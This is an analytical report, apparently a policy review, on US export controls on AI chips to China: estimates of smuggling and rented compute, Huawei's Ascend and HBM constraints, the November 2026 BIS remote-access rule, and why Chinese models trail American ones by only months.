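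Khan has reversed his recommendation on civilian sales. In 2021 he wanted to sell AI chips freely to peaceful Chinese companies, while the 2025 calculations count all of China's computing power together, whoever owns it. He still thinks that controls on tools keep China from making enough advanced chips, but he saw that shortage in 2021 as a source of influence over Chinese buyers and now sees it as a source of American advantage that exports would give away. Keeping that advantage is the goal Sullivan announced in September 2022, while Khan was in government.

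The reversal also has some basis in Khan's earlier work. Khan and Flynn warned in 2020 against restricting chip exports before controls on chipmaking tools had limited Chinese fabs. By 2025 those controls were in place, though with gaps, and China could make only a small number of advanced chips, so export restrictions had become less likely to send buyers to Chinese suppliers.

### How much to sell

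Much of the disagreement is about quantity. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the most important question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* considers even the 50 percent cap too generous, because it puts American computing power at only 9 to 12 times China's. It proposes approving only chips that perform no better than China's own widely available ones, which would still compete directly with Huawei. If Huawei keeps to its own schedule, that rule would exclude the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

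Some analysts think which chips China should be allowed to buy depends on how soon AI could greatly surpass human abilities. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* discusses an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who favour the tightest enforceable controls if superintelligence is within reach. If progress levels off instead, a temporary lead in computing power matters less, and market share matters more.

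Events in 2026 contradicted a prediction from each side. ITIF expected sales to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology, but Beijing decided how reliant they could be. Khan and colleagues expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers because Beijing had not yet restricted it. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary was closer, noting that China might refuse the H200 as it had refused the H20. Beijing now has a selective policy of its own. It allows imports of some foreign chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserves much of the demand for inference chips for Chinese suppliers.

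## Smuggling and rented computing abroad

Chinese companies have also obtained restricted American computing power without any licence, in three ways:

- Resale: a company in a third country buys finished chips and sends them on to China.
- Foundry orders: an intermediary gets a foreign foundry to make chips for a Chinese company that the foundry may not supply.
- Rental: a Chinese company rents computing time in a data centre abroad, so the chips never enter China.

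Resale and disguised foundry orders broke US rules. Renting computing abroad was generally legal until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

### Chips resold through third countries

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth about $2.5 billion to China, according to Fortune (2026). Prosecutors say the servers, which contained Nvidia H200s and B200s, went through a company in Southeast Asia. They have not accused Supermicro itself.

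The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought, some of which may not have reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Other passages suggest prosecutors believe at least half of the total reached China.

The other US prosecutions that Epoch AI lists are much smaller. One, against Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, reached China. Another involved about 1,600 H100s, and a third involved 400 A100s. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

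The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 and later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department confirmed an investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the investigation is criminal and that, according to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. As of 11 November, no charges had been reported against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

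The 50,000 GPUs in the gap could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not counted, rather than in China. Epoch AI therefore allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

### How many chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, into China that year. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist, who had also written the earlier paper, estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

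Grunewald and Fist simulated two kinds of smuggling many times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random each time. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers. In the other, cloud companies set up as fronts buy large batches directly from Nvidia or server makers and pass some of the chips on. Press reports mostly described shell companies, so Grunewald and Fist gave that method a 95 percent chance of being in use in 2024 and the cloud fronts only 20 percent. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases came to light later and involve large purchases, the kind they considered less likely, so they may have given too little weight to big operations.

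As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, advertising about 100,000 H100s in total. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several dealers may have advertised the same chips.

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. It converted each chip into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations the chip does per second, and estimated the total in two ways.

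One way to estimate smuggling into China starts from the chips that leave legitimate sales channels. Indictments and press reports allege diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling (Epoch AI's median assumption), the total is 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 if they detect 80 percent and 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent. Nearly all of the uncertainty in this method therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe.

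The other method starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sold, between about 200 and 12,000 a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining them gave a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median would be about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

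The table shows the medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to cover 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
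| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates of 140,000 and 660,000 differ mostly because they cover different periods and use different units. For 2024 alone, their chip counts are close. Epoch AI adds another year, in which it thinks about half of the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwell models, so the average chip counted as 1.7 H100s. The agreement on 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS.

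The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in December that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. That would be a million chips at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip of xAI's Colossus, or 600,000 at the 2.5 kilowatts that Nvidia gives for its newest GPUs. Both estimates are higher than Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after the period that Epoch AI covers, and smuggling may well have continued in between.

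The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, much of it private, but the firm also cites public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The totals differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese total.

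Some of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical for an AI server. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, that would buy about 220,000 GPUs. An average price can't show which chips are inside a server or whether someone had a licence for them, so the trade data are good evidence that the flow is large but weaker evidence of its exact size.

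### Huawei's processors from TSMC

Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips from TSMC since 2020, but TSMC still made large numbers of Huawei's AI processors. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and Huawei had obtained all of them through intermediaries. TSMC had alerted the US government to a possible violation in October 2024, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

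The newer Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips, before any losses in packaging. The highest estimate of Huawei's production in 2025 is 800,000. Huawei could have made most or all of its 910Cs that year from Taiwanese dies, so its output is weak evidence of what SMIC can make. This one failure may also have supplied China with more processors than all the smuggling of finished chips through 2025, although each die is much slower than an H100.

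The October 2022 rules already required a US licence for such orders, so the problem was identifying the customer. BIS responded by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries.

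### Renting chips in other countries

In January 2009, long before there were controls on AI chips, BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It repeated this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of the calculations, and the hardware stays where it is. A Chinese laboratory that could not import H100s was therefore free to use thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre that had obtained them legally.

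There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rented in this way. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and SemiAnalysis's trade figures both exclude it, so Chinese companies must have used more American computing power in total than either shows.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips for their own data centres abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, but rule changes in 2025 left some doubt about whether the requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese AI companies had bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that BIS had issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement had remained in force.

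### The AI Diffusion Rule

The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule caused the doubt. The Biden administration issued this rule in January 2025, a few days before leaving office. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country group, and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. Data centres that met security standards could apply for approval to import chips more easily. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

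The rule never took effect in practice. The chip industry and several allied governments objected to it, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next 18 months, exporters generally needed no licence to send AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore.

A licence requirement would have given officials a record of each large order and a chance to ask about the buyer before the chips left. Exports to Indonesia and Malaysia, the countries in SemiAnalysis's trade data, would have needed licences. The requirement would not have stopped every smuggler, since people who lie to a server maker may also lie to BIS. Still, the withdrawal probably made smuggling easier in 2025 and 2026, though nobody can say by how much.

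### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's replacement rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds two licence requirements.

Exporters need a licence, for one, if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose parent is based in one of these places. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 come to 2.7 times the threshold.

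The rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. A data centre that buys chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company.

BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show each user. BIS argues that these systems pose less of a security threat.

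The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS can add countries to the list and threatens trade measures against governments that tolerate evasion. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

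Companies in the region reacted within weeks. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for some projects.

The rule still leaves a gap inside the United States. It controls exports of chips and their transfer abroad, so it does not cover a chip installed in Texas. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

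### Checking where chips are

Location verification would let officials notice missing chips without sending inspectors. Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could require regular proof as a condition of an export licence.

The usual design relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key that only that chip holds. No signal can travel faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server (half of 10 × 300, because the signal goes both ways). A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out all of mainland China. Signals in real networks travel slower than light, so each data centre needs a server fairly close to it.

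If thousands of chips stopped replying to location checks, as might have happened with the GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia and BIS could find out within days. Someone would still have to investigate where the chips had gone. The checks also do nothing about rental, because a chip in Malaysia passes no matter who is using it.

BIS has few investigators. As of May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers, and in 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Its whole budget was $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals, compared with the $55 million a year BIS had to enforce export controls.

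Exporters have little reason to make up for this. They face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a company that asks few questions takes less risk than one that investigates and ignores what it finds. Grunewald and Fist therefore propose that owners report to BIS, with serial numbers, whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location outside the United States within three months. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers and giving BIS the $313 million budget that the White House had requested for 2026.

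### What CSET foresaw in 2021

CSET accurately described the rental problem almost six years before BIS acted on it. In a January 2021 brief, CSET warned that cloud services were a "backdoor" to chips that China could not import. It suggested checks on large customers and a licence requirement whenever a customer would have needed a licence to import the same chips. The table compares this with the new rule.

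| | CSET, January 2021 | BIS, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Large purchases, with no figure | TPP of 12 million |
| Who checks customers | Cloud companies | Data centres, chip exporters and foundries |
| Chinese civilian customers | Allowed | Need a licence, except for recommender systems |
| Other governments | Join the controls by agreement | Face penalties if they tolerate evasion |
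| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Not covered if the chips never leave the country |

The last row is surprising because CSET's example was a Chinese buyer that sets up a U.S. shell company and rents computing from American cloud companies.

CSET did less well on the resale of finished chips. The reporting rule it proposed for AI chips covered only sales to or within countries of concern. Smuggled servers are sold on paper to companies in Malaysia or Singapore, so those sales would not appear in the reports. The later shipment to China would have to be reported, but only by the smuggler. For this reason, the notification system that Grunewald and Fist propose covers every country.

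The brief also covered which goods to control in much more detail than who would enforce the controls. That was reasonable for chipmaking tools, which are hard to move, but a $400,000 server fits in a crate and works wherever there is power and cooling. As the controls moved from tools to finished chips, they depended much more on inspectors, and BIS did not get the money to hire enough of them.

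The harm from the delay in controlling rentals is hard to measure, but it is smaller than the dates suggest. Chinese companies could buy A100s until October 2022, so controlling cloud access before then would have achieved little. The delay therefore mattered for about four years. Even if the government had adopted CSET's proposal as written in 2021, most Chinese AI laboratories could have kept renting as civilian customers. The delay mainly set back the later goal of keeping the largest possible lead over China.

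Rental also leaves the United States with more control than smuggling does. Chinese laboratories keep the models they trained on rented chips, but the chips stay in Malaysia or Singapore, and their owners can stop the service when a licence runs out. BIS has no similar way to cut off a server that is already in China.

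## What the controls did to China's AI computing power

Chinese companies almost certainly have less AI computing power than they would have had without the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and smuggled chips fall far short of making up the difference. The size of the loss is much harder to estimate. Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones, so it is unclear how much the loss has mattered.

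### Adding up the chips

Chinese companies get computing power from chips made at home, bought legally, smuggled, or rented abroad. To estimate the total, an analyst converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents and adds them up. Based on calculation speed, an H200 counts as 1, Huawei's Ascend 950 as about 0.5, and an H20 as 0.15, so a million H20s provide as much computing power as 150,000 H200s. This measure doesn't account for memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for generating text.

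Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, was about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million. Huawei's production adds about 880,000 for 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese production, which would put China's production that year at about 1.1 million. Nobody has a good figure for rented chips, so any total for what Chinese companies can use is probably too low.

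### Huawei's Ascend chips

CSET's *Pushing the Limits*, a data snapshot from June 2024, examined the Ascend 910B, then Huawei's latest AI chip, and found signs that the controls were hindering production. Four months later, TSMC alerted the US government that it might have been making Huawei's processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would have shipped far fewer without TSMC's dies. Huawei's shipments therefore understated how much the controls were holding back Chinese fabs.

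McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000, and Epoch AI later settled on 800,000.

In November 2025, McGuire told Congress that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best. The gap has since grown. Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit calculations a second, 6.75 times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and McGuire forecasts almost the same. Both forecasts rely on the companies' published roadmaps, so their agreement adds little confidence.

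The table gives Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's production in 2026. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
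| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4.0 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, which matches a Wall Street Journal report on the company's expected shipments. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* had relayed a smaller plan for about 600,000 910Cs. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's chips provide only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

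The 950 calculates more slowly than the older 910C. Huawei cut the chip's two processor dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because it now depends more on SMIC. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that SMIC gets 70 percent good dies from a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. At that defect rate, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's. Since a wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, it would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones.

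Price narrows the gap with Nvidia somewhat. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, then per dollar the B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculation but no more memory bandwidth. However, Huawei's less mature software wastes more of the hardware's capacity than Nvidia's does. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 79 percent based on their specifications.

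Huawei compensates partly with large systems such as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard system links 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's system can exchange data at full speed, but in Huawei's the speed depends on how far apart the chips are and how busy the network is. Large systems help Huawei use its chips well, but they don't relieve the shortage, and a single SuperPoD needs more than 2 percent of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

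### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

The shortage now comes mainly from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the memory market, and they cannot meet demand even from buyers they are free to supply.

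On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on exports of HBM to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the plans had leaked nearly six months earlier. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. China obtained about 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

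The ban covers only HBM sold on its own, so HBM already attached to a permitted chip could still enter China. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors exploited this by supplying non-functional chips with HBM attached. Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM by assuming that the same two companies' unusually high revenue came from selling it at $15 a gigabyte. It calls the estimate highly speculative.

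In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that the stockpile would soon run out, leaving Huawei with enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if HBM were plentiful. The forecast for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips. But Huawei still had some of the stockpile, and it designed the 950PR to work without HBM, so its total output was five times the forecast.

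That design limits how fast the 950PR can read its memory. At 1.6 terabytes a second, it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 23 times a second, compared with 57 times for a 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and keeps its HBM for the chips that generate the answer. The memory control has therefore restricted both how many chips Huawei can make and which jobs they can do well.

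Chip factories are a less immediate limit. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and thought 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an article in *American Affairs*, puts the upper bound on China's AI chip production at three million a year, from 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each. But it also forecasts that China's advanced fabs will reach almost 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that rate, three million dies would take about a month, so the true upper limit is much higher, though phone processors need part of that capacity.

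### CXMT's progress

HBM is made from DRAM, and China's best hope for replacing foreign HBM is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' study, estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It projects that CXMT will use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Besides making wafers, CXMT has to drill connections through the memory dies, stack them and test the result. A defect in one die can ruin a whole stack. *Innovation under Pressure* forecast that CXMT would make mostly older generations of HBM in 2026, with small amounts of the newer HBM3. CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of the year, but according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, it had not yet placed orders for mass production. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have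 a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the supplier of its own HBM.

If Downing is right, Epoch AI may have counted too many chips with Chinese HBM. Removing all 240,000 of these chips would lower Huawei's total from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which would hardly change the comparison with Nvidia.

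CXMT's success in ordinary memory is weak evidence of how well it can make HBM. Its shares rose after it went public in 2026, but experts disagreed over whether the rise reflected lasting progress or a temporary memory shortage (Ang, 2026, *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*).

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia even if CXMT expands as planned. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much computing power. In 2028, it projects 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much calculation per gigabyte, for an advantage of about 100 times. By then, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which depends partly on SMIC's manufacturing, would account for almost as much of the gap as the memory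 shortage. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up.

### Whether CSET missed memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) fits CSET's definition of a chokepoint well, because advanced AI chips need it and only companies from the United States and South Korea could supply it in volume. CSET's research of 2019 to 2021 did not single it out, however. The thresholds in CSET's plan applied to logic fabs, and CSET wanted South Korea's help mainly because Samsung could make advanced logic chips.

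The omission of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was avoidable. Nvidia's P100 already had HBM in 2016, and CSET used the P100's area for the hypothetical chip in its cost model. The model included the cost of the processor and its electricity but not the memory. Khan had also named faster access to memory as one reason AI chips outperform ordinary processors.

HBM was less obviously important then, since few companies were running large language models for millions of users. CSET's method would also have worked for memory if its researchers had applied it. Controls on etching and deposition tools affect memory makers too. CXMT has had no access to American tools since January 2025, and AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that better tools would have helped the company make advanced HBM. CSET chose the right kind of target but left out a component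 that could have been controlled years earlier, before Huawei stockpiled it.

### What China might have had

McGuire notes that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which allows a rough estimate of the computing power China lost. If Chinese companies had received 20 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, they would have gained about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times Huawei's output.

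The true loss could be smaller. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, so Chinese buyers might not have kept their share. McGuire replies that Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get the chips. Nvidia's production is also limited. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to Rubin chips for American customers, so additional sales to China would partly have meant fewer chips for other buyers.

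Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortfall. By May 2026, BIS had approved the export of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, each at least about as powerful as an H100. They would have added about as much computing power as Huawei supplied to China that year, but Beijing let in only a fraction of them.

A different estimate uses the five million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make with enough HBM. Those would be equivalent to almost four million H100s. The two estimates can't simply be added, because Chinese companies that could buy freely from Nvidia would have wanted fewer Ascends. Both are rough, but they suggest that Chinese companies lost several times as much computing power as Huawei actually produced in 2026.

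### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The gap between AI models is much smaller. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the rich democracies as dominant in chips but level with China in models. In August, four of the five best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. But the best American models are closed, and Chinese models trail them. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that the lag could reach nine months.

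Better algorithms explain part of the difference. By one estimate, they cut the computing needed for a given result sixfold a year. At that rate, nine months of progress cuts it by a factor of 6^0.75, or 3.8, so a laboratory with about a quarter of its rival's computing power could match the rival's model nine months later. A laboratory with one twenty-fifth, roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, would need almost two years. The actual lag is shorter, so Chinese laboratories must have had other advantages.

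A single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations. About 33,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their advertised 16-bit speed could do that much work in 90 days, and China had the equivalent of about two million H100s. A shortage therefore limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many users it can serve long before it makes a leading model impossible to train.

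Chinese laboratories have also used distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. This lets them benefit from American computing power without having the chips. A small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that Chinese laboratories have enough computing power of their own.

*Innovation under Pressure* nevertheless concludes that the chokepoint strategy has failed. Its main evidence is the progress of Chinese toolmakers, and it projects that by 2028 new Chinese fabs will be able to use domestic machines for half of their tools. This progress is a serious long-term drawback of the controls, but it doesn't show that China has enough AI chips now, and the article says that Chinese industry is still far from independent.

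Others think the controls take years to have their full effect. Chips bought before a rule remain useful long after it, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of DeepSeek's success to such flaws in the early controls. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper. Patel and colleagues argued that without the controls, DeepSeek would have released its next models by September 2025. That claim is hard to test, though DeepSeek did lose time on a failed attempt to train a model with Huawei chips.

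Chinese laboratories have also kept using American chips. Western hardware produced most of DeepSeek's answers in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, partly because software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

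The clearest recent evidence comes from Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory. It expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the interval depended only on computing power, Moonshot would be getting about half of its supply from abroad. The delay may not happen, because Moonshot could obtain more chips at home and its foreign suppliers could still get licences.

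Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large. The delay supports the view that Chinese laboratories depended on American technology, but export controls caused only part of the delay.

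The evidence better supports the view that the controls are slow to take effect and that China still uses American chips than the view that the controls have failed outright. Their effect on Chinese AI models has been modest so far, and the restriction on rented chips will be a much harder test.

### What would narrow the uncertainty

Nobody can observe how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, or how strongly Beijing would have backed Huawei and CXMT. Better data could still rule out some of the explanations.

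The largest gap in the evidence is about rented computing. Data centres and exporters now need licences to supply large Chinese customers, so BIS should soon have records of how many chips those customers use. Even totals without company names would show whether rented chips are a small supplement or a main source of computing power.

Teardowns of the 950DT could identify who made its memory and processor dies. Huawei could expect its memory supply to grow if the memory came from CXMT, but the supply would depend on old stock and smuggling if it came from Samsung or SK Hynix. The H100-equivalent figures would also be more meaningful with measurements of how much of an Ascend's advertised speed developers get in real training runs.

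To study the effect on models, researchers could compare laboratories that rented many chips abroad with those that rented few, before and after 17 February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends. If the time between model releases grew mainly at the laboratories that rented many, the loss of rented chips would be the likely cause. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so researchers would also need to account for how much each laboratory had relied on distillation.

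## Costs to chip firms and China's retaliation

CSET expected toolmakers to lose sales to China for about two years and then make them up elsewhere. Instead, toolmakers sold more to China than before. CSET also thought China might restrict raw materials but played down the danger. By 2025, China's controls on rare earths were strong enough to win concessions on American export controls.

### Why toolmakers were supposed to recover

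The argument in CSET's 2021 brief has four steps:

1. The world wants about the same number of chips wherever the fabs are.
2. A fab of a given capacity needs about the same tools in any country, so if China cannot build it, another country will build it and buy the machines.
3. All the countries that make a tool withhold it together, so no rival takes the Chinese orders.
4. Toolmakers therefore lose sales only until the new fabs are ready for equipment.

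CSET estimated the wait at two years. During that time, toolmakers would lose $11.2 billion of gross margin if the controls covered every Chinese fab, or $920 million if they had a 16 nm threshold.

CSET allowed for one permanent loss. Chinese subsidies pay for tools that an ordinary market would not support, and nobody elsewhere would buy those.

### Sales to China after 2022

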